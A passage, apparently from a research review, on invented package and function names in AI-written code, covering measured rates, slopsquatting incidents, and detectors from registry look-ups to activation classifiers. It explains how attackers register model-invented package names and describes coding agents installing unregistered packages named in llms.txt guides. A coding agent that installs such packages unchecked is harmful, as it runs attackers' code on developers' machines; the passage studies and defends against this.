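A more direct way to recognise a generic sentence is to test whether it fits other functions equally well. A researcher could show a reader the sentence and 20 other functions from the same project, then count how many it describes. "Returns null if no account matches the given email" might fit one of them, while "Retrieves data from the database" might fit 12. Repeating the test with functions from other projects would show whether the sentence contains anything specific to the original project.

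This test should be separate from a check for truth. The description of `getJobID` fails both, because it is false for its own method and would suit methods in many other projects. The comment about accounts and emails is false but quite specific, so it fails only the check for truth.

The copying program by Liu, Xia and colleagues was a crude version of this test for commit messages, because it measured how well a message written for one change would serve for another. Even in the cleaned data, more than a quarter of the copied messages were close in meaning to the developer's own. Many changes are routine, and a short message that fits several of them may be all a developer needs. Researchers would therefore need to run the test on developers' own text as well, for comparison.

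## Observation of registries, real code and incidents

Saved conversations, package registries and company records provide evidence from real use, where researchers do not choose the prompts. However, most exist for other purposes, and few contain a direct count of invented names.

### Invented modules in real conversations

*WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) examined code that ChatGPT wrote for real users, taken from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Of the 837,989 conversations, 82,843 contained code, including 60,451 pieces of Python and 15,943 of JavaScript. About three-quarters of the conversations with code used versions of GPT-3.5 and the rest used GPT-4, so the results are a historical baseline.

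To find invented modules, the researchers extracted the names in import statements and set aside standard modules and any name listed on PyPI or npm. They then checked the remaining names using a language model with web search and reviewed the doubtful ones by hand. Of the 1,984 different Python modules, 285 (14.4%) did not exist, compared with 21 of 606 (3.5%) for JavaScript. Of the invented Python names, 210 occurred only once and none occurred 50 times or more.

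The 14.4% is a share of distinct names, not of mentions, so it can't be compared directly with Churilov's rates of 3.63% to 5.02%. NumPy counts once no matter how many programs import it, and so does a name that ChatGPT invented in a single answer.

The published counts allow a rough conversion. The 210 names that occurred once account for 210 occurrences, and the other 75 occurred between 2 and 49 times each. The total is therefore between

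210 + 75 × 2 = 360 and 210 + 75 × 49 = 3,885

or 0.6 to 6.4 invented names per 100 pieces of Python code. In Churilov's study, 3.9% to 5.9% of answers to Python prompts contained an invented package. The two sources are therefore compatible, although the true figure for WildChat is probably towards the lower end, because few names in such collections come close to the maximum. A lower rate would make sense. Many users ask for short programs that need only popular libraries or none, whereas half of the sampled prompts came from descriptions of particular packages.

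The method could also overcount or undercount invented names. Khanmohammadi and colleagues link invented modules to less common tasks and to user-defined functions. If a user's project has its own file called `billing.py`, the line `import billing` is correct, but the method would count the name as invented because no registry lists it. If the registry lists were newer than the conversations, an invented name that someone had since registered would count as real.

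The researchers also gave some of the prompts to five newer models and concluded that these hallucinate less, but the evidence for this is poor. Invented names made up 47 of 403 Python modules (11.7%), slightly less than before, but 21 of 325 JavaScript packages (6.5%), almost twice the earlier share. The test also used only prompts that had led ChatGPT to write vulnerable code. The researchers report 47 invented Python names but also report that 132 of them occurred once, so one of the published counts must be wrong.

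### How slopsquatting works

An invented package name normally causes only an error message, because the installer cannot find the package. In slopsquatting, an attacker asks models many programming questions, collects the invented names that recur and uploads a malicious package under one of them. If a model later suggests that name and a developer or coding agent installs the package, the attacker's code can run. Anyone with an email address can register a package on PyPI or npm for free. Churilov estimates that generating nearly 200,000 model answers cost about $1,160.

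Seth Larson, a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, suggested the word "slopsquatting" in April 2025 for the practice of registering package names that code models invent. Andrew Nesbitt popularised it on the social network Mastodon. The word combines "slop", meaning low-quality AI output, with "typosquatting", the practice of registering misspellings of popular package names. The security researcher Bar Lanyado had already described slopsquatting attacks in 2023, before they had that name.

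Attackers cannot register every invented name. npm rejects some new names that are too similar to existing ones, and the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform reserves prefixes such as "Microsoft". Go has no central registry, so an invented Go package often has an address on a domain or account that someone else already owns. Churilov sent PyPI's security team an early list of names that all five models had invented. The team found that outsiders could register 41 of the more than 100 Python names on it.

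A name that a registry lookup would class as invented may belong to a company's internal package. An attacker who registers that name publicly could reach the company's developers, because some installers will replace an internal package with a public one of the same name, as Alex Birsan showed in 2021.

### Whether anyone registers the names

Because of a mistake, Churilov could measure how often people register invented names. On 30 April 2026, a day after privately reporting the shared names to PyPI and the security company Socket, Churilov accidentally put the list in a public repository, where it stayed until 7 November. Churilov then compared registrations of the published names with registrations of names that had never been public, using a plan written before checking the registries.

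People registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%) within about six months: 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones. The main test compared published names with unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented, using only groups of similar frequency and length that contained both kinds. In those groups, people had registered none of the 87 published names and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones.

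Publication had no visible effect, but the study could have missed a substantial one. It had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if publication raised the share of registered names from 1% to about 10.5%. In the comparison with all the unpublished names, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.1 to 4.2 percentage points. The data are therefore consistent with publication raising the rate to about 5%, nearly five times the rate for unpublished names.

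It was also a weak test of whether publishing invented names leads people to register them. People downloaded the archived copy of the list only 20 times, and an attacker who wanted such names could have generated them without the list. The 13 names that Churilov had printed in earlier versions of the paper were easier to find, and they included the one published name that someone registered.

Registration is not evidence of an attack, since researchers and defenders also reserve names. Churilov classified the 25 packages mostly from registry records:

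- 22 contained files that Churilov did not inspect.
- 1 contained malware, and npm removed it.
- 1 was an empty package whose publisher said it reserved the name.
- 1, the published name, was also empty.

At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the experiment, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI, though the registries had since removed it. Some of these names may not be strictly invented. A model could have learned the name from text written while the package was available, or an attacker could have picked it because people were already making the same mistake.

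A malware record does not always mean a criminal attack. According to OpenSourceMalware, researchers seeking rewards for finding security flaws were responsible for 25% to 41% of the malicious packages added to the OSV database between October 2024 and January 2025. Churilov took the malware records from the same database.

### Two names that spread

The best-known case of an invented package name is `huggingface-cli`. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, offers a command with that name, but developers get it by installing the package `huggingface_hub`. Models repeatedly told users to install `huggingface-cli` instead. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* (March 2024), Lanyado describes uploading an empty package under that name and reports more than 30,000 genuine downloads in three months. Lanyado also uploaded a package called `blabladsa123` to estimate how many downloads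 came from automatic scanners. Installation instructions in a repository for Alibaba research also contained the wrong name.

*Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower count of more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024, and cautions that their cause is unclear. A developer who knows the command could easily assume, without a model's help, that the package has the same name. The downloads are good evidence that many people or programs tried to install the wrong name, but weaker evidence that models caused the mistake. One automated build system can also download a package many times.

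Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security registered `react-codeshift` on npm on 14 January 2026, when 237 GitHub repositories already referred to it. As Eriksen explains in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, the name seems to combine two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. He traced all 237 references to a single change on 17 October 2025, which added 47 model-written "skills" (instruction files for coding agents). At least two of them told agents to run the nonexistent package with `npx`, which downloads an npm package if necessary and runs it.

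The 237 repositories therefore contain copies of one invention. About 100 were direct copies of the original repository, and one user had put the file in more than 30 others. The package had about 74 downloads on its first day, which is normal because scanners fetch new npm packages. It had 12 more over the next five days. Eriksen attributes these later downloads to agents following the instructions, which is plausible, but download counts do not show who or what made the requests.

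A researcher had registered the name of each of the two packages and left the package empty or harmless. Even so, the AI Incident Database lists `huggingface-cli` under *Incident 731*, whose title mentions "potential malware". Counting entries in such a database would mix researchers' tests with attacks.

Incident reports also leave out most ordinary failures. A developer who gets an installation error and corrects the package name has no reason to report it, and a company that installs malware may not discover where the package name came from. The reports cannot give a rate of harm because nobody knows how many suggestions developers followed.

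### Wrong names in documentation

People also write instructions for packages that do not exist. In July 2025 Eriksen followed the documentation of MikroORM, a database library, which said to run `npx mikro-orm-esm`, but npm had no package of that name. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen reports finding many similar cases and registering 128 of the names. These had 121,539 downloads in seven months, 79% of them for just three names.

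These three were names of real commands. For example, `depcruise` is a command in the package `dependency-cruiser`. If a project has already installed that package, `npx depcruise` runs the right program. Otherwise, `npx` looks for a package called `depcruise`, which anyone could have registered. The danger is the same as with an invented name, although no model had to invent one. `huggingface-cli` also began as the name of a real command, so it is closer to these cases than `react-codeshift` is.

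One of the three, `openapi-generator-cli`, also had far more downloads, with 3,994 in a single week compared with the 12 later downloads of `react-codeshift`. Scanners account for some of this traffic, at 60 to 100 downloads per release, but cannot account for most of it.

Coding agents can also act on nonexistent names that they read rather than invent. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* (August 2026) describes a study of `llms.txt` files, which websites publish as guides for AI systems. The files on 120 of 6,214 domains (1.9%) pointed to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered some of the names and uploaded packages that sent them a signal when installed. The first signal from a Fortune 500 company arrived in less than an hour, and a few dozen more followed.

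The study is evidence that agents install packages without checking them properly. It does not measure how often models invent names, because the wrong references had several possible causes, including human error, renamed packages and model-written documentation.

### Private code at one company

Security cases are selected because something went wrong, whereas *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers ordinary work. The study followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using 196,212 pull requests from the company's private repositories. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output with AI within a year.

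Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. He and colleagues attribute only part of the increase to the tools, and their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5.

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly across the company and did not rise among developers after they adopted AI. If models had regularly put nonexistent functions into working software, reverts would likely have become more common. The repositories were private, so their code was probably absent from the models' training data, which makes this some of the most relevant evidence on everyday use.

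Reverts are still indirect evidence, because an invented name that a developer, compiler or test catches before the merge never leads to one. The study therefore cannot show how often models invented names or how much time people spent correcting them. Developers can also repair a mistake with a new change instead of undoing the old one. At the level of AI use in April 2026, the estimated number of bug-fix pull requests per developer was 2.6 times what it would have been without AI, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. However, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same repository.

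The number of reverts can also grow while their share of pull requests stays flat or falls. By the same kind of estimate, AI use increased reverts per developer by a factor of 1.4, but total pull requests grew faster, so the share fell. Meanwhile, the proportion of pull requests that a person reviewed dropped from 89% to 68%, so people had fewer chances to notice an invented name in a comment or in code that seldom runs.

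Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a figure compatible with no gain. Older repositories may contain more private conventions that models do not know, which could explain the difference. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, and He and colleagues could not fully separate the two explanations. The company gave its developers unlimited use of AI tools, so its gains may be larger than those at most companies.

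### What developers say about trust

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. Its 2026 survey had 30,903 responses from 169 countries. One question asked how much respondents trusted "the output from AI tools or AI agents as part of your workflow", and 14,304 people answered as follows (Stack Overflow, 2026).

| Answer | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0 |
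| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3 |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3 |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3 |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6 |
| Not sure / I do not use AI tools | 0.5 |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that begin "I trust it" and reports that trust rose from 31% in 2025 to more than 87% in 2026. The two figures are not comparable, because the 2025 survey asked about the accuracy of AI tools. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 46% of respondents distrusted their accuracy in 2025. A developer who checks every line could have chosen "distrust" in 2025 and the first answer in the table in 2026 without changing their mind.

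The sample is not random either. Our World in Data notes that people who often use Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. Fewer than half of the respondents answered the trust question, and those with strong views about AI may have been more willing to answer it.

Developers also seem to use AI most where they can catch its mistakes. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they know, while 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Someone who knows a private project well can recognise an invented function at once, even if the model has never seen the code, but a newcomer might not. Surveys of developers miss any invented names that the respondents didn't notice.

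## Tests of detectors for invented names in code

A program can find many invented names by checking whether what each name refers to exists. The check needs no access to the model, so it works on code from any source. The hard part is knowing where to look and what counts as a match.

### Resolving each name

The basic check has five steps:

1. Parse the code into a syntax tree, which records the role of each word.
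2. List the names the code uses, leaving out those it defines itself and those built into the language.
3. Look for each remaining name in the project's own files.
4. Look for the rest in the installed libraries, in the versions the project uses.
5. Look up any package that is still missing in the registry, and report every name that has no match.

In this invented example, a code model has written ten lines for a billing project. The file `billing/store.py` defines `get_account` but not `fetch_account_record`. The developer has installed PyYAML, and no registry lists `ledgerfmt`.

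```python
import json
import yaml
import ledgerfmt
from billing.store import fetch_account_record

def export_account(account_id, path):
    config = yaml.safe_load(open(path))
    account = fetch_account_record(account_id)
    text = ledgerfmt.render(account.to_row(), config["style"])
    return json.dumps({"text": text}, sort=True)
```

| Name | Result |
|---|---|
| `json.dumps`, `open` | Part of Python |
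| `yaml.safe_load` | Found in PyYAML |
| `config`, `account`, `text` | Defined in the code itself |
| `ledgerfmt` | Reported: no match anywhere |
| `fetch_account_record` | Reported: the file exists, but the function does not |
| `account.to_row` | Undecided: the type of `account` is unknown |
| `sort` | Undecided: `json.dumps` accepts extra parameters of any name |

The check cannot determine whether `to_row` exists because `account` comes from a function that does not exist, so one invented name can hide another. If the developer calls `get_account` instead, the check can look for `to_row` in the class of the object that function returns. This only works if the code annotates the return type or the checker can infer it, and much Python code has no type annotations.

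*Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis* (Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) gives nonexistent parameters as an example of errors that evade linters, which scan code for common mistakes. If code uses `sort` instead of the real parameter, `sort_keys`, Python rejects it only when the line runs.

Names that a program creates while it runs cause detectors both to flag real names and to miss invented ones. Django's generated methods, such as `get_status_display`, do not appear in the source code, so a simple check would report them as invented. Other Python classes accept any attribute name, and a check that allows for this must also accept invented names.

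Nor can name resolution detect a real name used wrongly, such as a function that deletes the account instead of exporting it.

### How much static analysis catches

*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* tested several tools on Python code written by six older or small models. Two of them, Mypy and Pyright, are ordinary type checkers, which infer what kind of object each name refers to. A third was a grammar of permitted library calls, built automatically from the libraries' documentation. The tasks came from DS-1000 (data science, 7 libraries), ODEX (79 libraries) and BigCodeBench (139 libraries).

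Pyright was generally the best of the three. Depending on the model and the tasks, it flagged 14% to 85% of the programs with a library hallucination, while the grammar flagged 6% to 20%. For example, the grammar missed the invented parameter `punctuation_pattern` in a call to `CountVectorizer` because the call did not begin with the library's name.

The researchers inspected a sample of about 200 hallucinations from each set of tasks to estimate the most that static analysis could catch. The table gives percentages.

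| Tasks | Flagged by Pyright, range across models | Sample: flagged by Mypy or Pyright | Sample: flagged for the right reason | Sample: detectable in principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 39–85 | 56.7 | 37.6 | 77.0 |
| ODEX | 26–71 | 19.0 | 4.0 | 70.5 |
| BigCodeBench | 14–44 | 23.0 | 10.0 | 48.5 |

The tools often flagged a faulty program because of something other than the hallucination, so the 85% figure overstates how many hallucinations they detected. The gap between the last two columns shows how much the tools could improve. Closing much of that gap would involve tracking how data change through a program. In the pandas library, for instance, selecting one column of a table gives a different type of object from selecting two, and the types have different methods.

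The study's estimated ceiling of 48.5% to 77% covers type errors as well as invented names. In 30.3% of the ODEX sample and 26.6% of the BigCodeBench sample, the error occurred because the task did not make the required output clear, so the model may not have invented anything. The ceiling for invented names alone could therefore be higher.

Pyright also raised many false alarms. Among BigCodeBench programs written by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3, only 28% to 34% of those it flagged contained an error.

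A warning did not reliably lead to a correct program. When o3-mini repaired GPT-4's failed DS-1000 programs using reports from the static analyser Pyright, the share of all GPT-4's programs that ran rose from 76.8% to 82.1%, but the share that gave correct answers rose only from 47.7% to 48.7%. Repairs by o3-mini without a static analyser did slightly better on both measures.

### Compiling and running the code

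In languages such as Java, a compiler resolves names across the whole program, with more type information than Python code usually provides. Running Python code provides still more information, because each object's exact type is available at run time. In the billing example, a run would eventually show that `sort` is invalid, which the static check could not determine. But Python stops at the first error, so the developer would have to fix lines 3 and 4 before a run could reach line 10.

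Running the code also reveals some real names used wrongly, if a test checks the result. *CodeHalu* (2024) detects hallucinations by execution and sorts them into mapping, naming, resource and logic hallucinations. Its definition covers code that does not run as expected or does not meet the requirements, so a failure rate measured this way covers more than invented names.

Tests cannot catch an invented name in code they do not run, such as an untriggered error handler. A coverage report lists the lines that the tests reached, and the developer has to rely on static checks for the rest.

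Tests can also miss an invented name on a line that does run. Developers often replace a slow or external component with a stand-in called a mock, and Python's standard mock object accepts any method name by default. If the model writes both the code and the test, the code can call `client.fetch_all_invoices()` on a mock and the test can pass, even though the real client has no such method. Developers can prevent this by restricting the mock to the methods of the real class.

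Running code is also unsafe if it requires installing an unknown package, because installation can run an attacker's code. The registry check should therefore come first.

### How a registry look-up goes wrong

A registry look-up can flag a correct import as invented because a module's name often differs from its package's name. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, collected 1,134 answers to BigCodeBench tasks from six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The only imports without a match on PyPI were `dateutil` and `cv2`, which are the correct module names for the packages python-dateutil and opencv-python. After allowing for such differences, they found no invented packages in the answers.

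These tasks mostly need well-known libraries, so the result is consistent with the higher rates Churilov measured on other prompts. But it shows that a simple look-up might produce only false alarms on ordinary tasks.

In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested a detector of invented names on code by Llama 3.1 8B, and most of its early warnings seem to have been false. At first, the model ran out of retries on 79% of prompts without producing an answer the detector accepted. This fell to 57% when they stopped the detector from treating words in English sentences and abbreviations such as `np` as package names. It fell to 30% when they added a table of 24 modules whose packages have different names and updated the classifier's software. The sets of prompts overlapped but were not identical, so the sizes of the drops are approximate.

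A look-up can also accept an invented name because someone has registered it, either for an unrelated project or for an attack. npm replaces some malicious packages with harmless placeholders, so a look-up still finds their names. This was true of the 13 npm names that Churilov linked to earlier malware. Some training methods also use the registry to teach models which names are real, so an attacker who registers an invented name could cause a model to learn it as correct.

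These two kinds of error can occur together. Raj and Sahu found that 90 of the 179 names their detector flagged were on PyPI, and they conclude that about half of the model's hallucinations were already registered as low-quality lookalikes. However, 54 of those 90 flags were for `pil`, `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`. These are the correct module names of established packages, except that `PIL` is capitalised, so many of the flags may have been for correct imports.

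The detector could not correct such cases because it checked its table of module names only when PyPI had no match. Raj and Sahu chose this order for security. If the table came first, an attacker could register a package called `cv2` and the detector would approve it as a form of opencv-python.

Checking imports and installation commands separately would remove much of the conflict. The line `import PIL` is correct if the project has installed Pillow, whereas `pip install pil` tries to install whatever someone has registered under that name. A detector can check the import against the project's installed packages and the command against the registry. The import check also helps with a company's internal packages, which no public registry lists.

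### Age, owner and purpose

When a name matches a package in the registry, the package's details can help show whether it is the one the developer needs. Its age is useful because a model cannot have learned about a package created after its training data ended. If the model suggests such a package's name without having seen it in the prompt or in search results, the match is probably a coincidence or an attack.

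Hillah and colleagues built a detector that uses a package's age, number of releases, author and summary. They tested it on 600 more answers to prompts for obscure or invented libraries. It flagged ten answers that a plain look-up had accepted, but these involved only two packages, both named in the prompts. Both packages were less than six months old and had an empty author field. Hillah and colleagues do not claim that either is malicious, and both may be legitimate new projects.

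The detector attaches a probability to each warning so that a team can block the most serious ones and review the rest. A missing package gets about 0.98, and a recent package with no author gets 0.30. The 0.30 is an engineering judgement, meant to be revised as people confirm or reject warnings. The test cannot show whether it is accurate, because the test's labels treated every package on PyPI as real.

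Raj and Sahu trained a classifier on ten features of a package and its name. A simple rule that flags a package only if it has neither a listed maintainer nor a link to GitHub did just as well. The average F1 was 0.99 out of 1 for the rule and 0.98 for the classifier. But each test set contained only 2 to 12 invented names. PyPI's public interface also usually does not report maintainers, so in practice the rule may often depend on the GitHub link alone, which an attacker could easily add.

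Similarity to a well-known name is weaker evidence than it seems. PyPI has about 857,000 packages and npm about 4.2 million, so almost any short name is close to a real one. Of the 104 names that all five models Churilov tested invented, 81 were within two single-character changes of a registered package's name.

A package's purpose may be the most useful clue. If the code uses `ledgerfmt` to format invoices but the registry describes it as a chess game, the match is clearly wrong. Neither detector compares how the code uses a package with the registry's description. Hillah and colleagues check only whether the summary is empty or a single word.

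### Warnings from the model itself

A model's own uncertainty could help detect invented names where there is no list of valid ones. The simplest measure is the probability the model gave to each token. Suppose it writes `fetch_account_record` in three tokens, with probabilities of 0.20, 0.90 and 0.95. The whole name has a probability of 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.17, but the average of the three is 0.68. The average obscures the low probability of the first token, so a detector should use the lowest value or the product. Jain and colleagues used the lowest value to decide when to retrieve documentation.

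A model can give a name a low probability because several names would be correct, rather than because it is guessing about a fact. For example, a model that needs a new local variable can choose `total`, `amount` or `sum_due`, each with a modest probability. A model can also give a high probability to an invented name that follows a strong convention. Gao and colleagues warn that overconfidence makes hallucinations more likely to go undetected.

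#### Disagreement between samples

Another method is to ask the same question several times and flag names that change between answers. If a model gives an invented name a probability of 0.3 each time, three independent samples will all contain it only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). At a probability of 0.95, all three will contain it 86% of the time. The method therefore catches inconsistent guesses but misses names the model invents consistently. Spracklen and colleagues found that many invented packages recurred in all ten repeated runs.

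When the detector flagged a name, Raj and Sahu's system retried the answer at a higher temperature, which cleared 28 of 114 flagged answers. The system then passed 85 of the remaining prompts to the larger Llama 3.3 70B, and the detector flagged 71 of the new answers (84%). The two models often invented the same names, but the 84% probably overstates their agreement because a false alarm about a correct import would recur with any model that wrote the same import.

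A model from another company is a better but imperfect second opinion. In Churilov's study, each pair of models shared 17% to 34% of the distinct names that either one invented, so a second model would disagree about most of them. But the names that all five models invented are among the most frequent, and also the most attractive to attackers, so agreement between models is least reliable for the names that could do the most harm.

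#### Classifiers trained on activations

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token, may contain information about errors that is missing from its output. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) trained small classifiers on the activations of four open models to predict whether a program would pass its tests. The programs were answers to the algorithmic puzzles in LiveCodeBench and the tasks in BigCodeBench.

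The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random correct program above a random incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each score is the best from six choices of which tokens to read, so it may be slightly too high.

| Model | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench | Trained on LiveCodeBench, tested on BigCodeBench | Trained on BigCodeBench, tested on LiveCodeBench |
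|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

The classifiers were much weaker on BigCodeBench, where programs depend on libraries and a wrong function name is more likely to be the problem. They retained some predictive ability on this unseen benchmark, but their scores of 0.58 to 0.65 are of little practical use.

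Klassert also tested the classifier on each of BigCodeBench's seven domains, such as cryptography or networking, after training it on the other six. Averaged over the domains, the AUROC changed by between −0.02 and +0.02, depending on the model. The classifiers transferred well between domains, although their AUROC was low to begin with. All the tasks came from the same public benchmark, and a private codebase could differ from them much more than the domains differ from each other.

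The labels show whether code failed its tests, not whether it contained invented names, and the classifiers may partly measure how hard a task is. On LiveCodeBench, classifiers using activations at the first token of the answer reached an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.86, before the model had written the code that contained the error.

Klassert tested the activation classifier on a public set of Qwen3-Coder programs that other researchers had used to test six ways of adjusting the model's output probabilities. The classifier judged 85.3% of the programs correctly, compared with 82.7% for the best of the six methods, so most of the useful information was available without access to the activations.

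Finding the faulty line was harder. Among programs already known to be wrong, the three most suspicious lines included a faulty one in 81% of Qwen3-Coder's programs and 71% of GPT-OSS-20B's, compared with 59% and 38% for three lines chosen at random. When the test also included correct programs, the best F1 for individual lines was 0.32 out of 1. The line labels mark whatever a language model changed when it repaired the program, so they are approximate.

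*CoHalLo* (2025) also uses a model's internal state to find suspicious lines of code. It reconstructs a syntax tree from the activations, compares it with the tree of the actual code and uses the differences to locate hallucinations.

### How many warnings are right

A detector can perform well on a balanced test and still give mostly false warnings in use, because real names far outnumber invented ones. Suppose that 4% of names are invented, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of real names. Out of 1,000 names, 40 are invented and the detector catches 36. It also flags 48 of the 960 real names. Only 36 of its 84 warnings, or 43%, are right. In general,

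share of warnings that are right = r · s / (r · s + (1 − r) · f)

where r is the share of names that are invented, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of real names that it wrongly flags.

Reducing false alarms helps more here than catching more invented names. If the detector caught all 40 invented names, 45% of its warnings would be right. If it still caught 36 but wrongly flagged only 1% of real names, 79% of its warnings would be right.

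The share of warnings that are correct also depends heavily on how familiar the code is. If only 0.5% of names are invented, as might happen with popular libraries, 8% of the same detector's warnings would be correct. GPT-4o invented a function in 33% of Jain and colleagues' tasks with rarely used cloud functions, and at that rate 90% of the warnings would be correct. In practice, the gain on unfamiliar code would probably be smaller, because private names and missing type information also cause more false alarms.

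A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, it would confirm about 32 of the 36 correct warnings and only 2 or 3 of the 48 false ones, so 93% of the remaining warnings would be correct. Two registry look-ups that both fail to distinguish modules from packages would not achieve this, because they would make the same errors.

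### Which check suits which failure

| Failure | Most suitable check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A project-owned function that no file defines | Name resolution across the repository | Names created at run time |
| A method or parameter that a library lacks | A type checker with the installed version, then a test that runs the line | Missing types and untested lines |
| A package that nobody has registered | A registry look-up before installation | Internal packages and differing module names |
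| An invented package name that someone has registered | The package's age, owner and purpose | New legitimate packages and well-disguised attacks |
| A real function used wrongly | A test of the result | Cases that the tests do not cover |
| An invented name in a comment | A search of the repository, then a check of the claim | Comments that mention no names |

Warnings from the model are most useful for deciding which code a person should review first, especially when the developer has no tests and no complete list of valid names. They are too unreliable to use for approving package installations, because a model can assign high confidence to a name that an attacker has registered.
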